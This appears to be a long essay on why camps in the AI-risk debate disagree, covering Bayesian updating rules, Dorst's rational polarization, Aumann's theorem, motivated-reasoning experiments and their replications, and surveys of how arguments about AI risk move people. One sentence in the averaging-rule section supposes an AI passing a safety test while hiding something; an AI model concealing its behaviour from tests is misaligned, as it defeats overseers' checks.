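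Kelly doesn't think this habit is obviously unreasonable, since scientists also spend more effort on results their theories can't explain than on results they can. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) reads him as committed to the view that selective scrutiny is rational. He is more guarded about the resulting beliefs. He imagines someone whose only source of information about a man named Leopold passes on everything bad and withholds everything good. This person's low opinion of Leopold is reasonable until they learn about the filtering, and then it needs correcting. People who know that they search harder for faults in the other side's evidence are in the same position, so they should be less confident of views they have held for a long time. Kelly gives no figure for the correction, and it is hard to estimate because people don't know which faults they would have found in their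 own side's evidence if they had looked.

### The averaging test

The rule that a prior must equal the weighted average of the possible posteriors limits the changes of opinion that people can see coming. In symbols, it is

$$P(H) = P(E)\,P(H \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(H \mid \text{not } E)$$

The two readers of the company's announcement both pass this test. Before the announcement, the trusting reader thought a record score 49.5 percent likely, and would have moved to 76 percent on the disputed claim if the record came and to 25 percent if it did not. The wary reader thought a record 46 percent likely, and would have moved to 43 percent on the claim if it came and to 56 percent if it did not. Weighted by how likely each reader thought a record was, each reader's two possible estimates average to about 50 percent.

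Anyone who lowers a forecast because a company announces a record has to raise it when the company announces none. A sceptic who calls each record hype, and then takes a year without records as proof that AI has stalled, breaks this rule. So does a concerned person who becomes more worried when an AI system fails a safety test, and also more worried when it passes, because it may have been hiding something. Each reaction may be defensible alone, but they can't both be right. Suppose the concerned person is at 30 percent and would go to 40 on a failure and 35 on a pass. The current forecast should be the average of those two numbers, weighted by how likely each result is, but any such average is at least 35.

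Jern and colleagues use the term "inevitable belief reinforcement" for cases where a person's belief grows stronger whatever the evidence turns out to be. Their example is a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin gives red, black or green. No set of prior beliefs can make this rational, so it is much stronger evidence of a closed mind than belief polarization is. An observer can test for it by asking a person, before a result is known, how likely the result is and what they would forecast if it did or did not occur.

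The rule covers only what people can foresee about their own opinions. An outsider who knows more may be able to predict how two people's opinions will change without either of them being irrational. For example, a company employee who has already seen the record score knows which way each reader's opinion will move. People can also pass the test by saying that no result would change their opinion. That is consistent, but it commits them to the view that any given result is equally probable whether their claim is true or false, and they should be able to defend this view.

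### Can a predictable drift be rational?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks the averaging rule is too strict for real people. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst (2023) points out that people often know which way their opinions will drift. When the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard, he had no view about a technical dispute in philosophy on which most Oxford students took one side and most Harvard students took the other. He could predict what he would come to believe at each university, although his choice between them was no evidence about the dispute. A graduate with no firm view of AI could make a similar prediction before joining a group of AI safety researchers or a department of sceptical economists.

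Dorst extends the point to packages of beliefs in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. Someone undecided about both abortion and gun control can expect to end up as a Republican or a Democrat, and so to become more confident that the answers to the two questions go together. Most rational explanations of polarization, including Jern and colleagues', rule out belief changes that people can predict in themselves.

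Dorst traces the drift to ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that leaves people rationally unsure how to respond. Suppose Haley has a few seconds to decide whether a string of letters and blanks can form an English word. A fair coin was tossed beforehand, and the string can form a word only if the coin landed heads. When there is a word, she finds it half the time.

On the standard view, Haley should be certain of heads if she finds a word and drop to one-third if she doesn't. She finds one a quarter of the time, so the average is ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓, or 50 percent, as the rule requires. Dorst adds that some strings look more like words than others, and that she can be sensitive to this without being sure of it. When there is a word that she has missed, she should suspect as much and be at two-thirds, while if there is no word she should still be at one-third. The average is now

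$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac14 \times \tfrac23 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac{7}{12} \approx 58\%$$

These forecasts are never less accurate than the standard ones and sometimes more accurate, yet Haley can expect them to drift upwards.

Dorst explained to MIT News in *How do reasonable people disagree* that finding a flaw in a study gives clear evidence against it, but failing to find one can leave a reader unsure what to think. Two camps that each search the other's studies for flaws can therefore drift apart, even though each search makes its members more accurate on average. Kelly thinks people who know they scrutinize evidence selectively should correct for it, whereas Dorst thinks the drift can be rational even when they know.

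Over many coins, a drift of eight points leads Haley to believe that about 58 percent landed heads, and to be almost certain that more than half did. Someone who did the opposite task, in which tails produced the words, becomes almost certain that fewer than half did. To get this result, Dorst has to assume that Haley forgets each string after judging it, and he requires only that each step should improve her accuracy on the question she cares about. Under his stricter standard, a rational person can expect some drift on average but cannot confidently predict a large one. He concedes that readers might reasonably keep to the stricter standard.

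Dorst tested the idea on 250 people and excluded 25 of them for failing attention checks. Each participant judged four coin tosses. Some saw strings that formed a word only if the coin landed heads, and their average confidence in heads rose from 50 to 57.7 percent. Others saw strings that formed a word only if it landed tails, and they ended at 36.3 percent. Two comparison groups saw marbles drawn from urns. This evidence was sometimes weak but never ambiguous, because anyone could calculate what it showed. These groups ended much closer together, at 54.6 and 48.1 percent.

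The experiment shows that people's beliefs drift predictably, but it is weaker evidence that they do so for Dorst's reason. His model predicts that people who find no word will be more confident that one exists if they missed it than if there was none to find. Among those who said they had found nothing, confidence was 42 percent when there was a word and 39 percent when there wasn't, a difference that could easily be chance. A clearer difference appeared only when he changed the definition of "finding" a word after seeing the data. The participants may have made the ordinary mistake of lowering their confidence too little after an unsuccessful search.

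*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to the theory itself. If Haley can notice that a string looks like a word, she can decide beforehand how probable that impression is when there is a word and when there is none. Her evidence then has a definite likelihood ratio, and the drift disappears. The post grants that real people can't track so many probabilities, so their opinions may well drift, but it treats the drift as a sign of flawed reasoning.

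A comment below the post turns this into a bet. Haley sells a ticket that pays a dollar on heads for 50 cents. She also sells, in advance, a ticket that pays a dollar on tails for the price she expects to think fair after her search, which is 42 cents with her figures. The buyer therefore pays 92 cents for a certain dollar. But Haley would refuse the second sale, because she values the tails ticket at 50 cents now. Dorst's proof that nobody can trap her into a certain loss covers bets with terms fixed in advance. A trader who could always buy tails tickets at whatever price she thought fair after searching would still gain about 8 cents a ticket on average, so reasoning as she does can lose her money.

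The two sides disagree mainly about whether "rational" means the standard for an ideal reasoner or the best that a limited person can do. This makes only a limited difference to spotting a closed camp, because Haley's confidence still falls when there is no word, and on Dorst's account nobody can be certain that a single rational update will leave them more confident than before. Under his theory, a camp whose confidence rises on average may be rational, but a camp that treats every possible outcome as confirmation is not.

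### Why exchanging forecasts doesn't settle the dispute

Two people who have drifted apart could tell each other their forecasts. Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that under certain conditions this must end the disagreement. If two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

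Suppose two people's posteriors for an event are common knowledge between them, and the first person's is 70 percent. That posterior would be 70 percent whatever private information the first person might have, consistent with the common knowledge, so the average over those possibilities is also 70 percent. By the averaging rule, this average is the probability of the event given only what is common knowledge. The same reasoning applies to the second person's posterior, and since both started from the same prior, the two posteriors must be equal.

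Two people who exchange forecasts may both have reason to become more confident than either was before, rather than meet in the middle. Suppose both start at 50 percent on a claim, and each privately sees one independent piece of evidence. The first person's evidence is 3 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which moves them to 75 percent. The second person's is 9 times as likely, which moves them to 90 percent. When they exchange forecasts, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was. Multiplying the two ratios gives 27, so both should move to 96 percent. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a paper quoted by Econlib (2015), call another person's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

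People who argue about AI rarely meet these conditions. Their priors differ, as the priors of 0.1 and 25 percent did, and exchanging forecasts can't remove a difference that doesn't come from information. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, found four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses without stating. One is that both people commonly know which prior they share, and another is that they commonly know that each of them updates by the rules of probability. A sceptic who thinks fear has distorted a researcher's reasoning doesn't accept the second assumption, and neither does a researcher who thinks the sceptic is defending a reputation.

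The theorem is still useful because it shows what refusing to update implies. Someone who hears an informed opponent's forecast and doesn't change their own at all must think that the opponent started from a different prior, reasoned badly, or has no relevant information beyond their own. Any of these may be true, but each is a claim about the opponent that people can check.

### When it is fair to discount a source

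Many of these arguments depend on how much weight people give to a source, and giving a source less weight is not a fault in itself. It is reasonable to doubt a report of a herbal cure for cancer partly because of what it claims, just as the first doctor doubted the test result that named a rare disease.

A fair discount still leaves the evidence some weight. The first doctor allowed that the result naming L1 might be correct, and ended at 82 percent. If the doctor had counted only the other result, the answer would have been about 90 percent. Jern and colleagues warn that people become overconfident in this way when they judge unwelcome evidence spurious and then ignore it completely. A fair discount, like the doctor's, also gives the same answer whatever order the evidence arrives in. Someone who discounts whatever contradicts their current opinion will reach different answers depending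 on the order, as Kelly's experts showed.

It also matters why people discount a source. Both sides of a dispute can examine a company's record of exaggeration. But "They disagree with us, so they must be biased" is the circular reasoning that worried Sanchez. People who reason this way count the disagreement twice, first as a reason to distrust the source and then, once they have dismissed the source's evidence, as a reason to feel surer. People who have a fair reason for distrust should also apply it to reports they like. Anyone who dismisses a company's claims about its AI's abilities because the company profits from them should be just as careful with its warnings that the AI is powerful and dangerous, if those warnings could also attract investors.

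Finally, fair distrust of a source can shrink, even though people often learn whom to distrust from others in their own network. Suppose that before the record score, outside testers had reproduced the company's earlier results, and that this was three times as likely if its reports are reliable as if they are hype. The wary reader's trust would have risen from 20 to 43 percent, above the one-third at which the announcement starts to count in favour of the claim. The record would then have raised the reader's forecast from 50 to 55 percent instead of lowering it to 43. A wary reader who can't name any check that would raise their trust has made the distrust permanent.

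## Motivated reasoning and group identity: what the experiments show

The doctors and the readers of the company's announcement moved apart without wanting any particular answer, but real people often do want one. Motivated reasoning is thinking that bends towards the conclusion a person wants to reach. Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, studied a variety he called identity-protective cognition, in which the person's aim, conscious or not, is to stay in good standing with their group. If either habit is common among people who argue about AI, a camp could stay closed however much evidence reaches it. Experiments suggest that motive affects how people read evidence, but less than the best-known studies implied, and researchers find the effect of motive very hard to tell apart from that of an honest difference in priors.

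### The death penalty experiment

*Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979) reported the death penalty experiment whose results, according to Jern and colleagues, could have come from sound reasoning. The researchers surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views, half for the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared murder rates over time and the other compared neighbouring states with and without the penalty, and the researchers varied which method went with which finding.

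The students first read only a study's result and rated, from −8 to 8, how far it had changed their views. They then read about its method and criticisms of it, judged how well conducted and how convincing it was, explained their judgement in writing, and rated the change in their views again. Supporters of the death penalty rated the pro-deterrence study 3.1 points higher than the other for how well it was conducted, while opponents rated it 1.8 points lower. By the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour, and opponents 1.7 points further against.

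Lord and colleagues concluded that people accept welcome evidence at face value and scrutinise unwelcome evidence, so the same mixed evidence can drive two sides further apart. When students had read only a study's result, both groups moved towards its finding. After they read the details and criticisms, though, supporters reported a shift in favour whichever study they had just read (0.8 points for the welcome one and 0.7 for the unwelcome one), and opponents reported a shift against after either. If these reports are accurate, both groups strengthened their views whatever the study found, which no set of priors can justify.

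However, these numbers are the students' own reports of how their views had changed. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, point out that none of the later studies that measured people's views before and after they saw the evidence found that attitudes had polarized. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, did find that some people moved from a moderate view to an extreme one after reading mixed evidence, but they called this effect real but infrequent.

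Guess and Coppock also repeated the original experiment online in 2014 with 118 people and found the same pattern, with self-reported shifts about twice as large. They argue that the 1979 design couldn't show the effect of either study, because everyone read one on each side and there was no comparison group. They therefore randomly assigned other people to read two studies for deterrence, two against, or other combinations. Among people who started with moderate views, each study in favour raised average belief in deterrence by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and each study against lowered it by about the same amount. People who started with extreme views also moved towards the evidence, although for them the effect of the favourable studies was too small to distinguish from chance.

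Opinions about the death penalty itself moved much less than beliefs about deterrence. Among people with moderate views, a study with evidence against deterrence lowered support for the penalty by about 0.13 points. The smaller shift is reasonable, since many people support or oppose executions for reasons unrelated to murder rates. An experimenter who measures only support for a policy can therefore miss a real change in what people believe.

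### Skin cream and gun bans

Kahan thought identity matters more than the death penalty experiment could show, partly because of the incentives individuals face. An ordinary person's belief about climate change has no measurable effect on the climate. But people can lose trust, standing and even work if their friends and colleagues think they hold the wrong belief. So an individual can benefit from believing what the group believes, though everyone is worse off when all groups do this. People who reason well face the same pressure and are better at finding arguments for their group's view.

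This prediction contradicts a more common one, that the public disagrees about science because many people don't understand it. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the two against each other. In spring 2013 they gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each person then saw one table of results from an invented experiment. In one version, the experiment tested a cream for skin rashes:

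| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 74.8% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 83.6% |

Participants did not see the last column. They had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who didn't. The proportions show that patients did better without the cream, but anyone who compares only 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, concludes that it works. A second version swapped the column headings, so that the cream did work. Two more versions used the same numbers but described whether crime had gone up or down in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

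Overall, 59 percent of people got the answer wrong. Numeracy helped a good deal when the question was about skin cream, and three-quarters of the most numerate tenth answered correctly. When it was about a gun ban, only 57 percent of that group did. Liberal Democrats with high numeracy scores did well when the table showed that the ban had reduced crime, but little better than low scorers when it showed the opposite. Conservative Republicans showed the reverse pattern.

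Kahan and colleagues then estimated how much more likely people were to get the answer right when it suited their politics. The difference was 45 percentage points for people who had answered seven numeracy questions correctly and 25 for those who had answered three. Neither group showed a meaningful partisan difference on the skin cream problem. The researchers suggested that numerate people stop at the shortcut when it gives a welcome answer, and do the harder calculation only when it doesn't. This resembles the selective scrutiny that Kelly defended, except that here the question has a right answer and the habit leads people to get it wrong.

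The claim that the best reasoners polarize most rests on a difference of 20 points (45 versus 25) with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been as small as 4 points. Many of the people who argue about AI are highly numerate, and if Kahan is right, their skill would make the camps harder to reconcile.

### A technology without sides

Americans were divided over guns long before the experiment. Kahan's earlier work on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, is a closer parallel to AI because he studied public opinion before people had taken sides. *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication* (Kahan and Rejeski, 2009) describes a December 2006 survey of about 1,850 Americans. About 81 percent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, but 89 percent had a view on whether its benefits outweighed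 its risks.

The researchers gave 350 of these people two short paragraphs before asking for their opinion, one on possible benefits and one on possible risks. The information did not change the average opinion, but it moved two groups in opposite directions. On a four-point scale, where higher numbers meant more benefit, people with individualist values scored 2.73 with the information and 2.62 without it. People with communitarian values, who put more weight on the group, scored 2.54 with it and 2.70 without it. The two groups were almost level without the information and about 0.2 points apart with it.

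These shifts are small, and the study compared different people with and without the information, so it didn't track how any one person's view changed. Some of the other differences only just passed a lenient statistical test. Still, the study suggests how a camp might form. People with no settled view divided along their values once they had something to read. Prior beliefs can explain this too, since someone who thinks industry usually hides its mistakes has a reason to take the paragraph on risks more seriously.

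In the same survey, 83 percent of people who already knew a lot about nanotechnology thought its benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 47 percent of those who knew little. Giving people information did not make them more favourable. Kahan and Rejeski think it more likely that people who were already inclined to like the technology had read about it than that knowledge had made them favourable.

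### Whether the numeracy result holds up

Other researchers soon tried to repeat the gun ban experiment. Ballarini and Sloman (2017), in *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, found motivated reasoning overall, but did not find more of it among more numerate people. Kahan objected, in emails published on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog as *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), that people call a result a failed replication when the new study is far too small or differs in design from the original. Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, a guest post on Kahan's site, pointed out that Ballarini and Sloman's study had 66 students, of whom 1 percent were conservative, so it provided very little evidence about how politics and numeracy combine. Its participants also answered several problems each, while Kahan's had answered one.

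This was a fair complaint, and Kahan and Peters reported finding the effect again in a new sample of 1,596 people. But a rule that counts only large, representative samples should also apply to studies that agree with Kahan, and it left open whether other studies that met it would find the effect. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) partly met that standard. Its 746 participants, most of them British, read about a stricter immigration policy and its effect on radicalization. People again did better when the answer suited their values, but more numerate participants were no more divided than the rest. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money, so they might have missed a modest effect.

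Persson and colleagues (2021), in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy*, published their plan before collecting data, which stops researchers from choosing an analysis to get the result they want. Reviewers disagree about what the study found. The philosophical paper *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists it among those that did not find Kahan's effect, while the most thorough replication so far counts its results as mixed.

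Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) report that replication in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They used a panel of 2,355 people, twice the size of Kahan's sample, chosen to represent the American population, and checked with one of the original researchers that it was representative enough. Each participant saw Kahan's numbers applied to one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. More numerate people did better by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited their politics.

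On gun control, the topic Kahan studied, the pattern was the opposite of what he found, though the difference could be due to chance. When the correct answer suited people's politics, the share of correct responses rose by 19 points among those with below-average numeracy and by only 2 points among those with above-average numeracy. Group identity therefore seems to have a modest effect on how people read data, and there is no good evidence that skill with numbers makes it worse.

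The effect may also depend on the topic. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, Maguire and colleagues (2022) gave 1,114 people similar tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans answered almost identically, even though these questions were among the most partisan in the United States. Kahan himself thought identity rarely interferes with reasoning, because most factual questions, such as those about antibiotics or mobile phone radiation, never become badges of group membership.

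### Telling motive from prior belief

Even if the 9-point effect is reliable, it might come from prior beliefs rather than motivated reasoning. Tappin, Rand and their colleague Gordon Pennycook pointed out that Democrats and Republicans differ in what they already believe about gun bans as well as in group identity. Experimenters can randomly assign the table a person sees, but not the person's prior beliefs.

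Selective scrutiny can affect even arithmetic, and it doesn't require a motive. Someone confident that gun bans reduce crime has good reason to double-check data that at first glance suggest they don't. They may do so because the result surprises them, not because they care what their friends think. If numerate people rely more on their prior beliefs, Kahan's original result could appear even when no one's identity is at stake.

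Stagnaro and colleagues tried to separate political motive from prior belief by recording what people believed about the topic beforehand. People were 6 points more accurate when the correct answer agreed with their prior belief, and still 8 points more accurate when it agreed with their politics. This is some evidence for motive, but survey answers measure prior beliefs only roughly. If they captured only part of what people believed, some of the remaining 8 points is due to prior belief.

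The political scientist Andrew Little has shown why this problem is so stubborn. Suppose that a person who wants a claim to be true multiplies its odds by some factor *m*:

$$\text{stated odds} = m \times \text{likelihood ratio} \times \text{prior odds}$$

Suppose someone's evidence so far justifies 20 percent confidence in a claim, or odds of 1 to 4, but hope or fear makes them triple the odds. They then see evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Their stated odds are 3 × 2 × ¼, or 1.5, which is 60 percent. A person with no motive who started at 43 percent, or odds of 3 to 4, would also end at 60 after doubling those odds. Asking for the prior beforehand doesn't help much, because the same hope or fear would raise that answer to 43 percent too. The update from 43 to 60 would then look correct, even though the person's odds had been three times too high all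 along.

A member of an AI camp who updates by the right amount on each piece of evidence passes the tests for epistemic closure, but motivated reasoning may still have determined their initial belief.

The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment that avoids a problem with most other designs, which is that people start with different priors. He asked people factual questions with numerical answers, and each person gave the figure that they thought the truth was equally likely to be above or below. They then received a message saying that the truth was above their figure, or that it was below. The message came from either a source whose messages were always true or one whose messages were always false, and they had to judge which was more likely. Since they had considered both messages equally plausible, they had no reason to favour one source, whatever their priors. They nevertheless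 put more trust in messages that suited their party. The method depends on people reporting their midpoint honestly and carefully.

Researchers could do the same with questions about AI. The answers would have to be on record, such as the share of tasks a model completed on an obscure test or the number of incidents a company reported. If sceptics trusted the "lower" message more on questions about abilities, or concerned people trusted the "higher" message more on questions about incidents, their priors would be a hard way to explain it.

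### How far unwelcome evidence moves people

Nyhan concludes that evidence against people's beliefs about political facts seldom backfires by making them surer of those beliefs. Much of the worry about closed camps comes from the idea that it does. Guess and Coppock's results agree with Nyhan's conclusion. They looked for backfire in three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty, and found a sign of it in only one subgroup. People who thought gun control unimportant became slightly more favourable to it on one measure after seeing evidence against it, but this effect disappeared once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made.

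The minimum wage experiment shows the usual pattern most clearly because participants answered in dollars. They watched videos arguing for or against a higher minimum wage. Videos in favour raised the preferred hourly wage by about $1.51 among Democrats and $0.80 among Republicans, and videos against lowered it by about $1.38 and $1.05 respectively. Republicans preferred a lower wage than Democrats both before and after, but both parties moved toward the position in the videos they watched. Coppock has called this persuasion in parallel.

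People with much odder beliefs can also change their minds. In a study published in *Science* in 2024, Thomas Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited about 2,200 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory and had each discuss it with an AI model, which responded to the specific evidence that person had given. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. In a 2025 experiment, such dialogues worked even when people thought they were talking to a human, so the effect seems to come from the arguments rather than from special trust in AI.

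A drop of one fifth still leaves most of the belief in place, and a conspiracy theory is easier to refute than a forecast because the facts that refute it already exist. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports that AI models persuade people less when they think the model leans politically. An AI model that argued with sceptics about AI risk would have a similar disadvantage, since its maker has an interest in the answer.

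In a 2025 study of 6,181 Americans, Shauna Bowes and her co-authors found that conservatives and liberals differed only slightly in how well they updated their beliefs in response to evidence. The study was an adversarial collaboration, a joint project designed by researchers who disagree. Some of them expected conservatives to be more rigid, some expected people at both extremes to be, and some expected no difference. Conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about 0.05 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen conservative would be more rigid than a randomly chosen liberal about 51 times in 100. People at the extremes were also slightly more rigid, though not on every measure. AI's camps don't follow party lines, so the study doesn't show which of them is more closed, but it is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims that the other side has more rigid minds.

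### Experiments with arguments about AI

Few experimenters have tested how people respond to arguments about AI. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who wrote the book with Yudkowsky, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case that advanced AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions after that. In both surveys, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

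Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys and could be matched. The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. Most people, however, did not change their answer at all. Among the 35 who did, 29 went up and 6 went down, and familiarity with the subject made a large difference:

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
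|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The self-described experts changed their estimates least often, with two of the ten lowering theirs and eight not moving. All the groups began with similar estimates, so a high starting point doesn't explain the difference. The simplest explanation is that the experts had already heard the argument and taken it into account, in which case it should not have moved them again. Their stability could also be a sign of closed minds. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have been better able to follow the counterarguments. A sample of ten is too small to tell which explanation is right.

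The study has other weaknesses. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and there was no comparison group that heard a different talk. The audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction and began with a median estimate of around 50 percent, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 had a median of 5 percent. Listeners may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. After the talk, the share who were "very" or "completely" confident in their answers rose from 17 to 28 percent, and the survey described the top of that scale as a "firm, unchangeable view".

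For *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, in what it called a small and scrappy poll. In the main round, 500 people estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or take away much of humanity's power, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. About 65 percent gave the same answer, 20 percent raised their estimate and 15 percent lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 points.

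One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented, like the others, as a reason AI might threaten humanity, but its content was only that AI might contribute a great deal to music. Two of the ten real arguments were less effective than the decoy at raising people's estimates, and readers rated the decoy among the most compelling. Much of the change in estimates was therefore probably noise. Estimates changed most among people who answered with a slider, perhaps because it is hard to set a slider to the same position twice.

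An argument can also move people in the opposite direction from the one intended. In an early round, where counterarguments appeared underneath each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. The worst of the real arguments was the one from expert opinion, which said that experts give a substantial probability, such as 5 percent, to human extinction. A reader suggested an explanation in a comment. Respondents' initial estimates had a mean of 24 percent and a median of 11, so hearing that experts say about 5 was a reason to go down. It would be wrong to count this as backfire, because these people had updated towards the experts.

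In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI researchers and engineers to rate nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading a short text. Three of the four texts warned about the dangers of advanced technology, and the other was a news article about AI safety that did not mention extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the warnings changed opinions no more than the news article did. Field wondered whether people were being defensive. But a few minutes' reading is weak evidence for someone who has worked in a field for years, and only 87 participants got past the reading, too few to detect a small change.

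### What motive could explain in the AI dispute

Career is the motive with the most data, though they don't settle much. Field asked respondents what they worked on, and their average agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), differed sharply by job:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
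| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI (human-level AI or beyond) is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in each job hold the views that suit it, as motivated reasoning would predict. Safety researchers' salaries depend on AI being dangerous, which gives them a reason to think it is, while people who build AI have a reason to think it's safe. But the views may have come first, since people who fear a catastrophe have more reason to become safety researchers. The last row fits motivated reasoning less well, because people in industry were the most likely to reject the idea that safety work wastes time. The figures are also rough, since Field's sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where he was working.

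Field also found that experts who knew less about AI safety ideas worried less, and suggested that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But people who worry about AI are the most likely to read about AI safety, just as people in the nanotechnology survey who liked the technology had read more about it, so the worry may come before the reading. Sceptics who say that worried people don't understand how the systems work can point out that Field's most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, but it is just as unclear which came first in that case. Separating cause from effect would require recording people's forecasts before they took a job and again a few years later.

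People in both camps risk losing status if they change their minds. A sceptic who has mocked the industry's promises for a decade would lose face if AI transformed the economy in five years, and so would someone who had written a book on extinction if progress stalled. Kahan's logic applies most strongly to these people. A wrong forecast won't hurt them until its date arrives, which may be decades away, but their colleagues and readers notice a change of mind at once. However, Kahan expected identity to distort reasoning only where a belief has become a sign of group membership. Belief in a high or low probability of catastrophe is probably such a sign among the small groups of people who argue about AI for a living, but much less so among the wider public, whom the experiments have mostly sampled.

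The effect of money is harder to judge because financial interests don't always favor one side. An investor in an AI company gains if people think its products are powerful, may gain or lose if they think them dangerous, and loses if governments stop the work. A nonprofit that warns about AI depends on donors who share its worry, and a consultancy that advises firms to adopt AI depends on clients who share its hopes. Each camp accuses the other of letting money shape its views, but neither has shown in an experiment that money changed anyone's forecast.

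People's feelings about AI may affect their forecasts more than either camp admits. In the nanotechnology survey, whether people felt good or bad about the technology was the strongest predictor of how risky they thought it was, about twice as strong as the next one. Many people dread AI, and dread could raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe, though a high estimate is also a good reason for dread. Someone who finds the thought of catastrophe unbearable has a motive to dismiss it as science fiction. Feelings could therefore bias people in either camp, and an outsider can't tell the direction of the bias from the feeling alone.

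Stagnaro and colleagues found an effect of 9 points on a single reading of a single table, and people in the other experiments mostly moved the way the evidence pointed. But even a small bias from these motives can build up into a large gap. Suppose two people both start out giving an AI catastrophe a 5 percent chance, and then see seventeen pieces of evidence that, taken together, point neither way. One judges each piece a tenth less favourable to the claim than it is, and the other a tenth more. Each piece therefore multiplies the first person's odds by an extra factor of 0.9, and the second person's by 1.1. They end at about 1 percent and 21 percent, a gap like the one between the camps.

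On any single piece of strong evidence, these two people would move in the same direction and by nearly the same amount, so an experimenter would see parallel persuasion. Guess and Coppock could not have detected a difference that small between Democrats and Republicans. Their experiments therefore rule out camps that move away from the evidence, but not a small bias that accumulates over time.

Evidence also suggests that much of the gap would exist without motivated reasoning. The members of the public who answered AI Impacts had no careers in AI to protect, yet their estimates varied widely before they read anything, with a mean more than double the median. The podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts, where evidence is weak and starting assumptions matter a great deal. Motivated reasoning in both camps probably widens this disagreement,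 most of all among people who have made their reputations by taking a side, but nobody has measured by how much. Critics who attribute an opponent's forecast to career interests or fear have to accept that the same explanation could apply to their own.

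## Whom each camp trusts, and how that divides a community

Few people who argue about AI have tested an unreleased model or read the companies' internal safety reports. The rest rely on other people's accounts, so their conclusions depend on whom they believe. A community can split over trust even if nobody in it is protecting a career or trying to please a group.

### Bubbles and echo chambers

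C. Thi Nguyen (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes two conditions that people often confuse. An epistemic bubble is a group whose members do not hear relevant outside sources. It can form by accident, for example when people get their news from like-minded friends. In an echo chamber, members may hear outsiders often, but insiders have taught them to distrust what they hear. To belong, a person must accept the group's core beliefs, which include the reasons for distrusting everyone else.

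People in a bubble lack information, and reading more widely can supply it. Nguyen argues that in an echo chamber, exposure to outside views doesn't help and may even strengthen the group's beliefs, because insiders have told members in advance what outsiders will say. He borrows this idea from another philosopher, Endre Begby, who calls it evidential preemption. Suppose that experts would normally be three times as likely to deny a claim if it were false as if it were true. A leader tells followers that the experts are corrupt and will deny the claim whatever the facts are. Followers who accept this now think a denial is equally likely either way. For them the likelihood ratio is 1, so the denial doesn't change their confidence in the claim.

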